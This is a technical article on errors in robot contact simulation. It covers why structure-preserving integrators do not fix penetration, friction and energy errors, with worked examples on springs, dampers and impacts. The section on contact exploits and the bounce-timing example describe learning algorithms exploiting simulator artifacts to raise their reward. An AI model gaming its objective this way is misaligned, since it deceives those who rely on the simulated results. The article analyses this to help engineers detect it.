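# Contact, Penetration and Friction Errors That Structure-Preserving Integrators Do Not Fix

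## What happens in one simulated time step, and what a structure-preserving integrator guarantees

A rigid-body simulator computes how solid objects move under gravity, motor torques and the forces they exert on one another where they touch. Roboticists use it to check designs, predict the outcome of a candidate motion, and train controllers by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that would take too long and break too much on real hardware. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), a survey of simulators, puts the number of simulator calls needed to train one controller in the billions.

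A simulator advances in small time steps, and each step involves two separate approximations. The integrator updates positions and velocities from one instant to the next, and the contact solver computes the forces between touching bodies. A poor integrator can add energy even when no bodies touch, so that a simulated pendulum swings higher on every pass. Structure-preserving integrators are a good remedy for this in smooth motion because they preserve some geometric property of mechanics exactly in discrete time. This benefit does not automatically extend to contact forces, which come from the solver.

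### From free motion to new positions

Write q for the positions and joint angles of everything in the scene, v for the matching velocities and Δt for the step length. The simulator first computes the velocity that the system would reach without contact. With the mass matrix M, the motor torques τ and a term b that collects gravity, centrifugal and Coriolis effects, this free velocity is

v_f = v + Δt M⁻¹(τ − b).

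Next, collision detection returns the gap φ (negative if the bodies overlap), the closest points on the two surfaces, and the normal direction between them for each pair of nearby bodies. This stage has its own errors. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which none of eight methods for generating contact points gave correct information in every test case, a limitation that the contact solver alone cannot address.

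The geometry also yields the contact Jacobian J, a matrix that converts v into the contact velocity c = Jv, the relative velocity of the two surfaces at each contact. Its transpose converts contact forces back into forces on the whole mechanism. The contact solver then looks for an impulse λ, meaning a force times the step length, that changes the free velocity into the velocity at the end of the step:

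v⁺ = v_f + M⁻¹Jᵀλ.

Impulses are convenient here because a perfectly hard impact changes a velocity in no time at all, which would take an infinite force but only a finite impulse. Multiplying the equation by J gives the same statement at the contacts,

c⁺ = c_f + Gλ, with c_f = Jv_f and G = JM⁻¹Jᵀ.

G is the Delassus matrix. Its off-diagonal entries couple the contacts, so a push on one foot of a table also changes the velocity at the other feet. A rigid four-legged table touches the floor at more points than are needed to determine its motion. In such cases G has no inverse, so different sets of impulses can produce the same motion.

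Finally the simulator moves the bodies, q⁺ = q + Δt v⁺, and starts again.

Suppose a 1 kg block, treated as a point, rests on a floor and the time step is 0.01 s. Gravity gives it a free velocity of −0.098 m/s, downward into the floor. G is 1/m, so an upward impulse of 0.098 N·s brings the contact velocity to zero. Dividing that impulse by the step length gives a force of 9.8 N, the block's weight.

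### Symplectic Euler and the discrete action

Without contacts, the step reduces to

v⁺ = v + Δt a(q, v),
q⁺ = q + Δt v⁺,

where a is the acceleration. This is the symplectic Euler method, which Beker and colleagues describe as the choice of most simulation frameworks. It differs from the textbook explicit Euler method in one symbol: the position update uses the new velocity v⁺ where explicit Euler uses the old v.

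A unit mass on a spring shows how much that symbol matters. Let the spring have frequency ω, so that a = −ω²q and twice the energy is v² + ω²q². Substituting explicit Euler into this expression multiplies it by exactly 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step. With ωΔt = 0.1 the energy grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps. Symplectic Euler does not conserve the energy either, but the same algebra shows that it conserves

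v² + ω²q² − Δt ω²qv

exactly. The extra term is small when Δt is small, so the true energy wobbles (here by about 5% either side of a fixed value) and cannot drift. This conserved quantity is an example of a modified energy. For a general potential U the modified energy is a series that begins ½v² + U(q) − ½Δt U′(q)v, and the integrator nearly conserves a truncated version of it. Hairer, in *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, demonstrates the contrast on a particle in a potential with two wells, with a step size of 0.3. The explicit Euler solution spirals outwards, while the symplectic Euler solution appears to stay on a closed curve.

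The good behaviour has a source in the principle of stationary action. The action of a path is the time integral of kinetic minus potential energy, and among all paths between two fixed endpoints a mechanical system follows one that makes the action stationary. The usual way to build an integrator is to derive the equation of motion from this principle and then approximate the equation. A variational integrator approximates the action instead, by a sum over the steps:

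S_d = Σ Δt [ ½ ((q_{k+1} − q_k)/Δt)ᵀ M ((q_{k+1} − q_k)/Δt) − V(q_k) ],

where V is the potential energy. Hold the first and last positions fixed, set the derivative with respect to every position in between to zero, and the result is

M (q_{k+1} − 2q_k + q_{k−1})/Δt² = −∇V(q_k),

a discrete form of Newton's second law. If v_k stands for (q_k − q_{k−1})/Δt, this is symplectic Euler again. West's thesis, *Variational Integrators*, uses this sum as its opening example. Brüdigam, Sosnowski and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates*, take the same route to a robot simulator and extend it to rotating bodies. A closer approximation of the action gives a more accurate integrator, and Marsden and West (2001), in *Discrete mechanics and variational integrators*, derive many established schemes in this way, including the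 Verlet method of molecular dynamics.

### What the guarantee covers

Every variational integrator is symplectic. For a system with one coordinate, this means that a step may stretch or bend a patch of starting states in the plane of position and momentum, but it preserves the patch's area. Symplectic Euler preserves area because its velocity and position updates are each a shear of the plane. A solution can spiral out from an equilibrium, as explicit Euler's does, only if areas grow.

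If shifting or rotating the whole system leaves the discrete action unchanged, the integrator conserves the corresponding linear or angular momentum exactly at any step size, apart from rounding and solver error. This follows from a discrete version of Noether's theorem.

The promise about energy is weaker. For a symplectic method of order r (the power of Δt with which its error shrinks), Hairer gives the bound

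|H(t) − H(0)| ≤ C Δtʳ for all t up to e^{γ/(2ωΔt)},

where H is the true energy, ω now relates to the highest frequency in the motion, and C and γ are constants. The time limit is exponentially long when ωΔt is small. *General Techniques for Constructing Variational Integrators* (2011) puts the practical consequence briefly: the energy error stays bounded and shows no drift. One might ask for exact energy conservation on top of the rest, but West's thesis cites a theorem of Ge and Marsden (1988) by which an integrator cannot in general preserve energy, momentum and the symplectic structure all at once.

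The energy bound is guaranteed only when the forces derive from a smooth potential and the step is short compared with the fastest oscillation. Hairer used the symplectic Störmer–Verlet method to simulate 100 particles that attract and repel one another like atoms. Energy was well conserved at step sizes up to 0.04, but at 0.06 the error grew until it left the plot. The highest frequency times the step size, ωΔt, was about 1 at 0.04 and 1.5 at 0.06. Both values are too large for the theorem to apply, and Hairer notes that the result at 0.04 remains unexplained.

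Bounded energy error also does not guarantee that an individual trajectory is accurate. A variational integrator can include motors and friction as additional forces, and in West's thesis one tracks the energy decay of a damped system better than a standard high-order method does. But West recommends this approach for mainly conservative systems and expects little benefit where other forces dominate. A robot with strong motors and rubbing contacts may well be closer to the second case.

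In robot simulators that use joint angles as coordinates, the mass matrix changes with the pose, so symplectic Euler has to solve an implicit equation for the new momentum. Evaluating b at the old velocity instead takes less computation, but the resulting method, though it looks the same, generally lacks the same guarantee. A contact force that switches on at the moment of touching violates the smoothness condition in any coordinates, although some variational integrators extend the discrete action to impacts.

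### The exact contact law

The equation c⁺ = c_f + Gλ has two unknowns, the impulse λ and the final contact velocity c⁺, so a contact law has to supply another relation between them. Subscripts N and T mark the normal and tangential components of each quantity.

In the normal direction the law is the Signorini condition: bodies may not overlap, contact may only push, and it pushes only where the bodies touch. Beker and colleagues write it for one time step, in the notation used here, as

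0 ≤ λ_N ⊥ φ/Δt + c_N⁺ ≥ 0.

The symbol ⊥ means that the product of the two sides is zero, so at least one side must be zero, a relation called complementarity. The right-hand side multiplied by Δt is the gap that the simulator predicts for the end of the step. Either the simulator predicts a gap and there is no impulse, or an impulse acts and the bodies are predicted to end the step just touching. The prediction is linear because it uses J from the start of the step, so curved or rotating bodies can still overlap slightly after the move. Le Lidec and colleagues regard some overlap as unavoidable in fixed-step simulation unless the program projects the bodies back onto the permitted positions, which requires extra collision checks.

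Friction obeys Coulomb's law, which bounds the tangential impulse by the normal one through the friction coefficient μ:

‖λ_T‖ ≤ μλ_N.

The impulses that satisfy this form a cone around the normal, the friction cone. The bound alone does not fix the direction of friction. The maximum dissipation principle does: of all the tangential impulses that the cone allows, friction is the one that makes λ_T · c_T⁺ as negative as possible and so removes the most energy. For a sliding contact this gives

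λ_T = −μλ_N c_T⁺/‖c_T⁺‖,

an impulse at the edge of the cone, directly opposed to the slip. A sticking contact has c_T⁺ = 0, and its impulse may lie anywhere in the cone.

The block on the floor shows both outcomes. With μ = 0.5, its normal impulse of 0.098 newton-seconds limits the friction impulse to 0.049. A sideways push of 3 N delivers an impulse of 0.03 in one step, which friction cancels, so the block stays put. A push of 8 N delivers 0.08, which exceeds the friction limit, so the block ends the step sliding at 0.031 m/s.

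An impact needs one more rule, because nothing above determines how fast a ball leaves the floor. The most common choice is Newton's impact law, c_N⁺ = −e c_N⁻, where c_N⁻ and c_N⁺ are the normal velocities before and after the impact. The restitution coefficient e ranges from 0 (no bounce) to 1 (full bounce). For a ball that falls straight onto a fixed floor, the kinetic energy after the bounce is e² times the energy before it.

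The laws called "exact" here describe how contacts behave at the scale of a robot, leaving out the atomic repulsion and surface roughness that cause that behavior. Le Lidec and colleagues grant that the principles remain hypothetical, but find them generally well tested and arguably better than the relaxed versions in common simulators. Errors relative to the exact laws are therefore measured against an idealization, though it is a good one for hard objects.

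The idealized problem is hard to solve. Each contact may separate, stick or slide, and which it does depends on the velocities being solved for. Ten contacts allow 59,049 combinations. The combined problem is also not equivalent to a convex optimization problem, for which any local minimum is also the global one and reliable algorithms exist. Many simulators therefore solve a modified contact law, or stop an iterative solver before it converges.

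### Fixed steps and located impacts

A simulator must also handle impacts that fall between two time steps. An event-driven scheme integrates the smooth motion until it detects a contact event, applies the contact law, and restarts from the new velocities. This gives accurate impact times. *Differential-Algebraic Equations and Beyond* (2018) recommends the scheme where events are few and easy to predict, but warns that detecting frequent events can become the bottleneck of the simulation.

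A scheme that stops at every impact cannot simulate some motions without an additional rule. Suppose a ball leaves the floor at 1 m/s with e = 0.5. Its first flight lasts about 0.2 s and each later flight lasts half as long as the one before, so the ball bounces infinitely many times in about 0.41 s, and the scheme never gets past that moment. *Discussion of the Gear-Gupta-Leimkuhler method for impacting mechanical systems* (2015) gives this difficulty as a reason to prefer time-stepping.

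A time-stepping scheme keeps Δt fixed and computes the total impulse over each step, whether it came from steady pressure or from a collision. It does not locate impacts within the step, so a collision can be mistimed by up to Δt, which is a centimetre of travel at 1 m/s with a step of 0.01 s. Contacts can also appear or disappear only once per step (*A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems*, 2015). The best-established version is the Moreau–Jean scheme, which *Energy conservation and dissipation properties of time-integration methods for the nonsmooth elastodynamics* (2014) describes as low in accuracy but very robust in practice. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, most modern robotics simulators use time stepping because predicting every collision in a complex scene is intractable. They add that the lack of smoothness lowers the order of accuracy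 of these schemes even with a more advanced integrator.

### Optimizers and contact exploits

A rare contact error is mostly a nuisance to a person watching a simulation, but it matters much more when an optimizer, such as a motion planner or a reinforcement-learning algorithm, chooses the behaviour. An optimizer searches for whatever raises its score and does not separately check the physics. Suppose one candidate motion in ten thousand triggers an error that scores better than any physically correct motion. A search over a million candidates will find about a hundred such motions and return one of them. A learning algorithm will go on to repeat and refine that motion, so the rare error becomes its usual behaviour. A contact artifact is simulated motion or force that comes from the contact approximation rather than the physics being modelled, and a contact exploit is a plan or policy whose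 score depends on such an artifact. The dependence can be undramatic. For example, Brüdigam and colleagues warn that soft simulated contact can put the contact points in the wrong place, so that a robot copying the simulated motion fails to grasp the object.

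## Why the guarantee does not extend to contact forces

A symplectic integrator keeps the energy error small because, on a smooth problem, it follows a slightly different mechanical system almost exactly. The argument that establishes this is called backward error analysis. Ordinary error analysis measures the distance between the computed solution and the true one. In backward error analysis one looks instead for a differential equation whose exact solution passes through the computed points. If the original equation is ẏ = F(y), the modified one has the form

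ẏ = F(y) + Δt F₂(y) + Δt² F₃(y) + …

The correction terms come from expanding both the integrator's step and the exact motion in powers of Δt and matching them. *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer/Verlet method* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner) shows that this works to any order when F is infinitely differentiable. The series usually diverges, so one keeps only the first N terms. If the original system conserves an energy H and the integrator is symplectic, the truncated equation also conserves an energy, called the modified energy.

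The energy bound then follows by adding up small errors. The truncated equation conserves the modified energy exactly, and one step of the integrator departs from that equation by an amount of order Δtᴺ⁺¹. After t/Δt steps the modified energy has therefore changed by at most a multiple of Δtᴺt. For the Störmer–Verlet method, H differs from the modified energy by a term of order Δt², which gives

|H(t) − H(0)| ≤ C Δt² + C_N Δtᴺ t, for t ≤ Δt⁻ᴺ.

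The constant C_N depends on bounds for the derivatives of H up to order N + 1.

The argument holds only if the forces derive from a potential, since otherwise there is no H. The potential must also have bounded derivatives wherever the computed solution goes. Finally, the time step must stay fixed, because the correction terms contain Δt, so changing the step changes the modified energy.

Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, tested the smoothness condition largely in isolation. They trained neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms, computed forces as derivatives of that energy, and ran simulations with a fixed step. One network used only a limited number of neighbours for each atom, so its predicted energy could jump when one neighbour replaced another. That network did not conserve energy,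 but an otherwise identical one without the limit did, even though their average force errors on one test set were almost the same (44.11 and 43.96 millielectronvolts per ångström). The list of touching bodies in a contact simulator changes just as abruptly.

### Springs, impacts and friction

The mildest violation comes from a one-sided spring, a common model of soft contact. Its potential is ½kq² when the bodies overlap (q < 0) and zero when they do not. The force is continuous, but its slope jumps at q = 0, so the potential has no second derivative there. The first correction term in the modified energy of the Störmer–Verlet method contains that second derivative.

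Cottrell and Tupper (2006), in *Energy Drift in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, analysed a particle hitting such a spring. On either side of q = 0 the force is linear and an exact modified energy exists, but no single modified energy covers both sides. The particle leaves with slightly more or less energy than it arrived with, depending on when during a time step it made contact. Their result also holds for symplectic Euler. The integrator remains symplectic, because its velocity update is an area-preserving shear even when the force has a kink, but without a single modified energy for both sides, preserving area does not bound the energy.

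These errors accumulate over many collisions. Cottrell and Tupper simulated particles on a line that repel one another through one-sided springs, and found that the logarithm of the total energy behaves like a random walk. The average relative error per collision shrinks as Δt⁴ and its spread as Δt².

Energy does not always drift visibly when the theorem no longer applies. Toxvaerd and Dyre (2010), in *Shifted forces in molecular dynamics*, ran 2,000 particles for 10⁸ steps with forces that stop at a cut-off distance. The energy drifted when the force jumped to zero at the cut-off. When they shifted the force so that it reached zero continuously, the drift disappeared, although the slope of the force still jumped. The size of that jump in slope probably explains much of the difference from Cottrell and Tupper's results. Multiplied by Δt², it is roughly 10⁻⁴ in Toxvaerd and Dyre's simulation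 and 0.17 in one of Cottrell and Tupper's. Contact springs are usually stiff, which puts them closer to Cottrell and Tupper's case.

A rigid impact violates the guarantee's assumptions more severely because the velocity itself jumps. Tao and Jin (2021), in *Accurate and Efficient Simulations of Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems with Discontinuous Potentials*, study particles that meet a sudden step in the potential and either cross it or bounce off. A rigid wall is the limit of an infinitely high step. They construct symplectic integrators for this problem, but the method they recommend by default is not symplectic. They warn that backward error analysis no longer applies, so it is unclear whether being symplectic still helps in the long run.

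In *Geometric Numerical Integration of Inequality Constrained, Nonsmooth Hamiltonian Systems*, Kaufman and Pai (2010) took the obvious approach of inserting the rigid contact force into a good symplectic method like any other force. They used the implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates forces halfway between the old and new positions, to simulate a unit mass dropped from a height of 1. Within a single run, some bounces lost energy and others gained it.

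A particle without gravity shows how this happens. Suppose it approaches the floor at speed u and ends a step at depth s below it, with the midpoint of that step still above the floor. In the next step the contact force must bring the midpoint up to floor level, so the particle has to finish at height s, covering a distance 2s in time Δt. The midpoint rule makes this average speed equal to the mean of the old and new velocities, so the new velocity is u + 4s/Δt. If s is a quarter of uΔt, the particle rebounds at 2u, with four times its original energy. The size of the impulse depends on where the particle has to be placed, not on conserving energy. Kaufman and Pai use this observation to prove that no one-step symplectic method with a contact force inserted in this way can, in general, conserve energy even approximately. Evaluating the contact force at the end of the step made every bounce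 in their example lose energy, but the amount lost changed with tiny changes in the starting height.

Shortening the step to end exactly at the impact violates the guarantee's requirement of a fixed step size. Kaufman and Pai used a standard integrator of this type to simulate two masses joined by a spring, bouncing upright on the floor. The energy blew up after about 546 seconds of simulated time.

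Friction has no potential. If the 1 kg block, with μ = 0.5, slides one metre along the floor and one metre back, friction removes 9.8 J even though the block ends where it started. A conservative force would do zero net work on this round trip. With friction, the energy should fall by the right amount, so a bound that keeps it near its initial value would be the wrong requirement.

### Loss of order at contact

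Contact also limits accuracy. If a ball hits the floor at speed u and bounces back at the same speed, a time-stepping scheme that registers the impact up to Δt late leaves the ball's position wrong by up to 2uΔt from then on. This error is first order in Δt, however accurate the integrator is between impacts.

Higher-order methods can still help with the rest of the motion. Brüls, Acary and Cardona (2014), in *Simultaneous enforcement of constraints at position and velocity levels*, describe schemes that split each step, using a second-order rule for smooth forces and a first-order rule for impulses. An earlier scheme of this type still converges only at first order overall, but it loses much less energy to numerical damping. This is useful in a wind turbine, for example, where the blades vibrate smoothly while parts of the gearbox knock together. Tao and Jin reach third order with a symplectic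 method, but only when the potential has a single flat step, and they measure the error away from the moments of crossing.

### The energy balance of a contact step

Even without a modified energy, one can calculate exactly how much kinetic energy the contact impulses add or remove in a single step. Hold the mass matrix M fixed during the step and let KE_f = ½v_fᵀMv_f be the kinetic energy after the free step, before the contact solver acts. Substituting v⁺ = v_f + M⁻¹Jᵀλ into ½v⁺ᵀMv⁺ gives

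KE⁺ − KE_f = λᵀc_f + ½λᵀGλ.

Since c_f = c⁺ − Gλ, this becomes

KE⁺ − KE_f = λᵀc⁺ − ½λᵀGλ.

The quantity ½λᵀGλ is the kinetic energy that the same impulses would give the bodies if they started from rest. It is never negative, so the second term can only remove energy. Energy therefore increases only if λᵀc⁺ is larger than ½λᵀGλ.

For the block resting on the floor, the free step produces a kinetic energy of 0.0048 J. The contact impulse brings c⁺ to zero, so the first term vanishes and the second term removes exactly that energy. The comparison has to start from KE_f so that work done by gravity and motors is not attributed to the contact solver. The balance also omits changes in M as the pose changes and any energy stored in a contact spring.

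Now apply the balance to the exact contact law without restitution, for bodies that touch without overlapping. The Signorini condition makes λ_N c_N⁺ zero at every contact. Friction contributes λ_T · c_T⁺, which is zero if the contact sticks and −μλ_N‖c_T⁺‖ if it slides. Every term in λᵀc⁺ is therefore zero or negative, and

KE⁺ ≤ KE_f − ½λᵀGλ ≤ KE_f.

The exact inelastic law cannot add kinetic energy in a step, regardless of the number of contacts, the step length or the coupling between contacts. This is still true if a small gap φ remains at the start of the step, because the one-step Signorini condition then allows an impulse only when c_N⁺ = −φ/Δt, which is negative.

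### How a contact step can gain energy

A simulator can gain energy from contact only by departing from the conditions in that proof.

Forces computed from an old state are one common cause. Suppose the block is sliding at 0.02 m/s and the simulator uses that starting velocity to set friction, applying the full sliding impulse of 0.049 N·s backwards. The block ends the step moving backwards at 0.029 m/s. Friction now points in the same direction as the motion, so λᵀc⁺ is about +0.0014 J. The second term removes only 0.0012 J, so the block gains 0.0002 J from friction. The exact law would have stopped the block with an impulse of 0.02 N·s. A spring force computed from an old overlap can fail in a similar way, by pushing at full strength after the surfaces have begun to separate. A spring should do some positive work as it returns the energy it stored, but the simulated spring may return more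 than it stored.

A penetration correction makes λᵀc⁺ positive by design, since it demands that overlapping bodies end the step moving apart. One form is already present in the one-step Signorini condition: when φ is negative, an active contact must satisfy c_N⁺ = −φ/Δt, which is positive. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the Baumgarte version, which adds a separation speed proportional to the overlap. For a single frictionless contact the balance reduces to

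KE⁺ − KE_f = ½λ_N(c_N,f + c_N⁺),

where c_N,f is the normal part of c_f, so the step gains energy whenever the demanded separation speed exceeds the speed of approach. A deep overlap at low speed can thus eject a body that was barely moving.

Restitution also requires a positive c_N⁺. The same formula shows that one frictionless bounce with e ≤ 1 adds no energy, provided the simulator applies e to the approach speed at the end of the free step. With friction or several coupled contacts, some impact laws can add energy even when e ≤ 1.

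The last cause is a solver that stops too early, leaving an impulse at a contact that is already opening. Stopping early does not always add energy. In a frictionless problem without correction or restitution, the expression λᵀc_f + ½λᵀGλ is both the change in kinetic energy and the function that a standard solver minimizes. A solver that starts from zero impulse and lowers this function at every iteration cannot add energy, wherever it stops. But simulators often start from the previous step's impulses to save time, as Le Lidec and colleagues recommend. If the floor was supporting the block in the previous step and something now lifts it at 0.1 m/s, an uncorrected impulse of 0.098 N·s from that step nearly doubles the block's speed.

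### Wrong forces with a correct energy balance

An energy check misses another kind of contact error, in which the force at a sticking contact is wrong. When a contact sticks, c⁺ is zero, so λᵀc⁺ is zero whatever the force. Suppose two fingers squeeze the 1 kg block from the sides with 8 N each, again with μ = 0.5. Friction can supply at most 4 N per finger, or 8 N in total, against a weight of 9.8 N, so the block should fall. If the solver's approximate friction cone allows 30% too much friction, the limit becomes 10.4 N and the simulated block stays still. In each step the contact impulses remove exactly the kinetic energy that gravity added. The energy record therefore looks the same as for a grasp that can really hold the block, and a structure-preserving integrator does not correct the error.

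Contact forces can be wrong without affecting the motion. If a set of impulses λ₀ satisfies Jᵀλ₀ = 0, adding it to λ changes neither the velocities nor the energy. Le Lidec and colleagues found such forces when they dragged a simulated cube across a plane. Solvers that treat one contact at a time produced friction forces at the four corners that stretched the cube sideways while it was still sticking. These forces cancelled and did not affect the cube's motion, but they might not match the forces measured on a real object. A controller that takes contact forces as input, or a planner that limits a robot's grip force, would then use incorrect values.

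## Soft contact: springs, dampers and penetration

A penalty method computes the contact force from how far two bodies overlap, and often also from how fast the overlap changes. Positions and velocities then determine every force, even where rigid contact would leave the forces ambiguous. The drawback is that bodies must overlap before any force acts. *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on correcting simulated collisions with real measurements, describes this non-physical penetration as inevitable.

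The simplest penalty law is a one-sided spring,

f_N = kδ, with δ = max(0, −φ),

where f_N is the normal force, δ the depth of overlap and k the stiffness. A body at rest sinks until the spring carries its weight, which happens at δ = mg/k. With k = 10,000 N/m, the 1 kg block from the earlier examples sinks about 1 mm. Real surfaces also give way under load, but usually much less: Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, put the stiffness of steel at around 10⁷ N/m, at which the block would sink a thousandth of a millimetre. Where k is a numerical setting and not a measured property, the results depend on that setting, as *Direct numerical simulation of the dynamics of sliding rough surfaces* (2013) acknowledges.

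A stiffer spring reduces the overlap but needs shorter steps. During contact the block is a mass on a spring with frequency ω = √(k/m), and symplectic Euler exactly conserves the modified energy v² + ω²q² − Δt ω²qv. This keeps the motion bounded only if the modified energy is positive whenever q and v are not both zero, which requires ωΔt < 2. Beyond that limit, the curves of constant modified energy are hyperbolas instead of ellipses, and the motion can grow exponentially.

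The stiffness therefore has to stay below 4m/Δt², so the block sinks at least gΔt²/4, which is 0.25 mm for a step of 10 ms and 0.0025 mm for a step of 1 ms. These depths are harmless, but a light body under a heavy load can sink much further, because the limit on k depends on the body's mass and not on the load. If a robot presses a 0.1 kg object against the floor with a total force of 50 N, then at a step of 10 ms k cannot exceed 4,000 N/m, and the object sinks at least 12.5 mm.

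### Dampers that pull

A spring returns all the energy it stores, while real collisions lose some, so penalty laws usually include a damper. *Simultaneous Trajectory Optimization and Force Control with Soft Contact Mechanics* (2020) gives the two best-known forms. The linear spring-damper, or Kelvin–Voigt model, is

f_N = kδ + Dδ̇,

where δ̇ is the rate at which the overlap grows and D is a damping constant. At touchdown δ is zero but δ̇ is not, so the force jumps at once to D times the impact speed. On the way out δ̇ is negative, and once D|δ̇| exceeds kδ the total force is negative too. The floor then pulls on the body.

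This pull can be large. For a 1 kg mass landing at 1 m/s with k = 10,000 N/m, D = 40 N·s/m and no gravity, the damped-spring equation gives a force that jumps to 40 N at touchdown and changes sign while the mass is still 2.3 mm deep and moving out at 0.57 m/s. The pull then grows to 21 N at separation, about twice the mass's weight, and the mass leaves at 0.53 m/s. The pull violates the Signorini condition, which allows contact only to push. An energy check would not detect the error, because the pull removes energy, but a foot or a light object could get a brief tug that no dry surface would give. Setting negative forces to zero removes the pull, and the mass then leaves at 0.57 m/s.

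The Hunt–Crossley model instead makes the damping proportional to the overlap. In the form that *Irrotational Contact Fields* (2023) uses, with c_N the normal contact velocity (positive when the bodies separate) and d a dissipation constant,

f_N = kδ · max(0, 1 − d c_N).

The force now starts from zero, which avoids the non-physical jump at touchdown, as *Predicting the Post-Impact Velocity of a Robotic Arm via Rigid Multibody Models* (2020) points out. A body that rebounds freely never exceeds the speed 1/d, because the force fades as the body approaches that speed. The maximum with zero matters when something else, such as a robot arm, pulls the surfaces apart faster than 1/d. Without the maximum, the contact force would again pull the surfaces together.

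The Hunt–Crossley law also makes the bounce depend on speed. Integrating the equation of motion over one impact gives a relation between the impact speed u and the rebound speed w,

dw + ln(1 − dw) = ln(1 + du) − du.

This relation between impact speed and rebound speed does not depend on the mass or the stiffness. With d = 0.5 s/m, a body that arrives at 1 m/s leaves at 0.75 m/s, while one that arrives at 0.1 m/s leaves at 0.097 m/s. With the linear damper, the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed is the same at every impact speed but changes with the mass.

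### A bounce whose energy depends on timing

Cottrell and Tupper found that the energy of a bounce on an undamped spring depends on when during a time step the contact begins. The small example below, calculated by hand rather than measured in a simulator, shows how large this error can be and how a controller could use it.

A unit mass approaches the floor at speed 1, with ω² = 0.25, Δt = 1 and no gravity. The contact lasts about six steps. Contact for the 1 kg block is resolved just as coarsely (ωΔt = 0.5) with a step of 1 ms and k = 250,000 N/m, a spring stiff enough to keep the static overlap to 0.04 mm.

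In every step that starts with the mass below the surface, symplectic Euler conserves v² + ω²q² − Δt ω²qv. In every step that starts above the surface there is no force, so v² stays the same. Any lasting change must therefore come from the two crossings of the surface. Let the mass arrive at speed u, and let s be its depth at the first sample below the surface. The sample before was at height uΔt − s. Inserting q = −s and v = −u into the conserved expression gives u² − ω²s(uΔt − s). On the way out, let r be the height of the first sample above the surface and w the speed there. The same expression now equals w² − ω²r(wΔt − r), where wΔt − r is the depth of the last sample below the surface. Setting the two equal gives

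w² − u² = ω² [ r(wΔt − r) − s(uΔt − s) ].

Each product is the height of one sample times the depth of its neighbour across the surface. The mass gains energy if the product on the way out is larger than the product on the way in. The table shows two bounces step by step, one with the first sample just below the surface and one with it at q = −0.3.

| Sample | q (first sample just below 0) | v | q (first sample at −0.3) | v |
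|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −1.000 | −0.300 | −1.000 |
| 1 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.225 | −0.925 |
| 2 | −1.750 | −0.750 | −1.844 | −0.619 |
| 3 | −2.063 | −0.313 | −2.002 | −0.158 |
| 4 | −1.859 | 0.203 | −1.659 | 0.343 |
| 5 | −1.191 | 0.668 | −0.902 | 0.757 |
| 6 | −0.226 | 0.966 | 0.081 | 0.983 |
| 7 | 0.797 | 1.022 | | |

The first mass leaves with 4.5% more kinetic energy than it had on arrival, and the second with 3.4% less. These changes match the formula. In the first case, the product is zero on the way in and 0.180 on the way out, and a quarter of 0.180 is 0.045.

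Doubling the impact speed doubles every distance but leaves the relative change the same, so for a given ωΔt the change depends only on the fraction of the step left after touchdown. Over all possible fractions, it ranges from −4.3% to +4.5%, with an average of +0.06%. The changes from bounces at random times therefore almost cancel, in line with the random walk that Cottrell and Tupper found.

A controller that times its touchdowns can do better than this average. If it gains 4.5% on every bounce, the energy doubles after 16 bounces. The timing adjustment is tiny, since half of a 1 ms step at 1 m/s corresponds to half a millimetre of leg length. A learning algorithm could find this timing without representing the time step, provided its reward rises slightly when the foot lands at the right moment. Random disturbances of about a millimetre to the foot's position would spread the touchdowns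 over the whole step and remove most of the gain.

### Energy and leverage from overlap

An overlap of depth δ stores the energy ½kδ², which gravity or the robot's motors normally supply. When the robot presses the 0.1 kg object with 50 N and the overlap is 12.5 mm, the spring holds 0.31 J. If the robot's hand slips off and all the energy goes into the object, the object leaves at 2.5 m/s, whereas a hard object on a hard floor would have stored almost nothing. A body that starts the simulation in overlap has this energy even though nothing supplied it. With k = 100,000 N/m, the spring throws the 1 kg block about 13 cm into the air if the block starts 5 mm too deep.

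Frizza (2026), in *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, describes training a small robot arm to pick up a cube in MuJoCo, a simulator whose contacts are compliant because of a regularized optimization problem rather than an explicit spring. He had made the gripper's contacts very stiff because it sank too far into objects, but training runs then crashed occasionally. In the recorded states, the gripper squeezed the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed. Replacing the detailed gripper shape with plain boxes and changing the friction settings improved the grip enough for him to restore the default stiffness, after which crashes were rare. Stored energy, a time step too long for the stiffness, or both could explain the ejected cube.

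Overlap also changes what a simulated robot can hold. Suppose a gripper squeezes the 1 kg block near its lower edge, so that only the top 3 mm of each finger lies against the block and the rest hangs below it. Solid fingers could hold the block only by friction. But if a simulated finger sinks more than 3 mm into the side, its shortest way out is straight down. If the collision detector takes the contact normal along the shortest way out, the finger pushes the block up instead of sideways. At a stiffness of 4,000 N/m, the 3 mm of vertical overlap produces 12 N per finger, which is more than the block's weight, so the grasp would work without friction.

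A hand can similarly close on an object that is too big for it. In some of the grasps in DexGraspNet, a dataset of computer-generated grasps for a multi-fingered hand, the fingers cut deep into the object. *Intersection-free Robot Manipulation with Soft-Rigid Coupled Incremental Potential Contact* (2023) repairs such grasps with a simulator that does not permit overlap. The project page shows one grasp that remains valid after the repair and another that does not, because the object is too large and too flat for the hand. These examples show that a grasp with visible overlap may or may not have depended on that overlap, but two examples do not give a failure rate.

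Simulated feet also sink into the ground. Kurtz and Castro dropped a model of the four-legged robot Spot on the ground, using a time step of 1 ms and otherwise default settings. It penetrated the ground by up to 3.1 cm in MuJoCo and 6.4 mm in their own simulator. They stress that the test compared speed, not quality, and that the simulators use different stiffness settings. Still, 3 cm of penetration is enough for the ground to support parts of a foot or leg that would not touch a hard floor.

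### Shorter steps and implicit springs

With the spring stiffness k fixed, a shorter step reduces the possible energy error at each bounce. Each product in the bounce formula is at most a quarter of the square of the distance travelled in one step, so the relative energy change per bounce is at most about (ωΔt)²/4. A step ten times shorter makes this bound a hundred times smaller. But a shorter step also permits a stiffer spring, which a user bothered by overlap will be tempted to use. If k also rises by a factor of 100, the overlap under a given load falls by that factor, but ωΔt and the possible energy gain per bounce stay the same.

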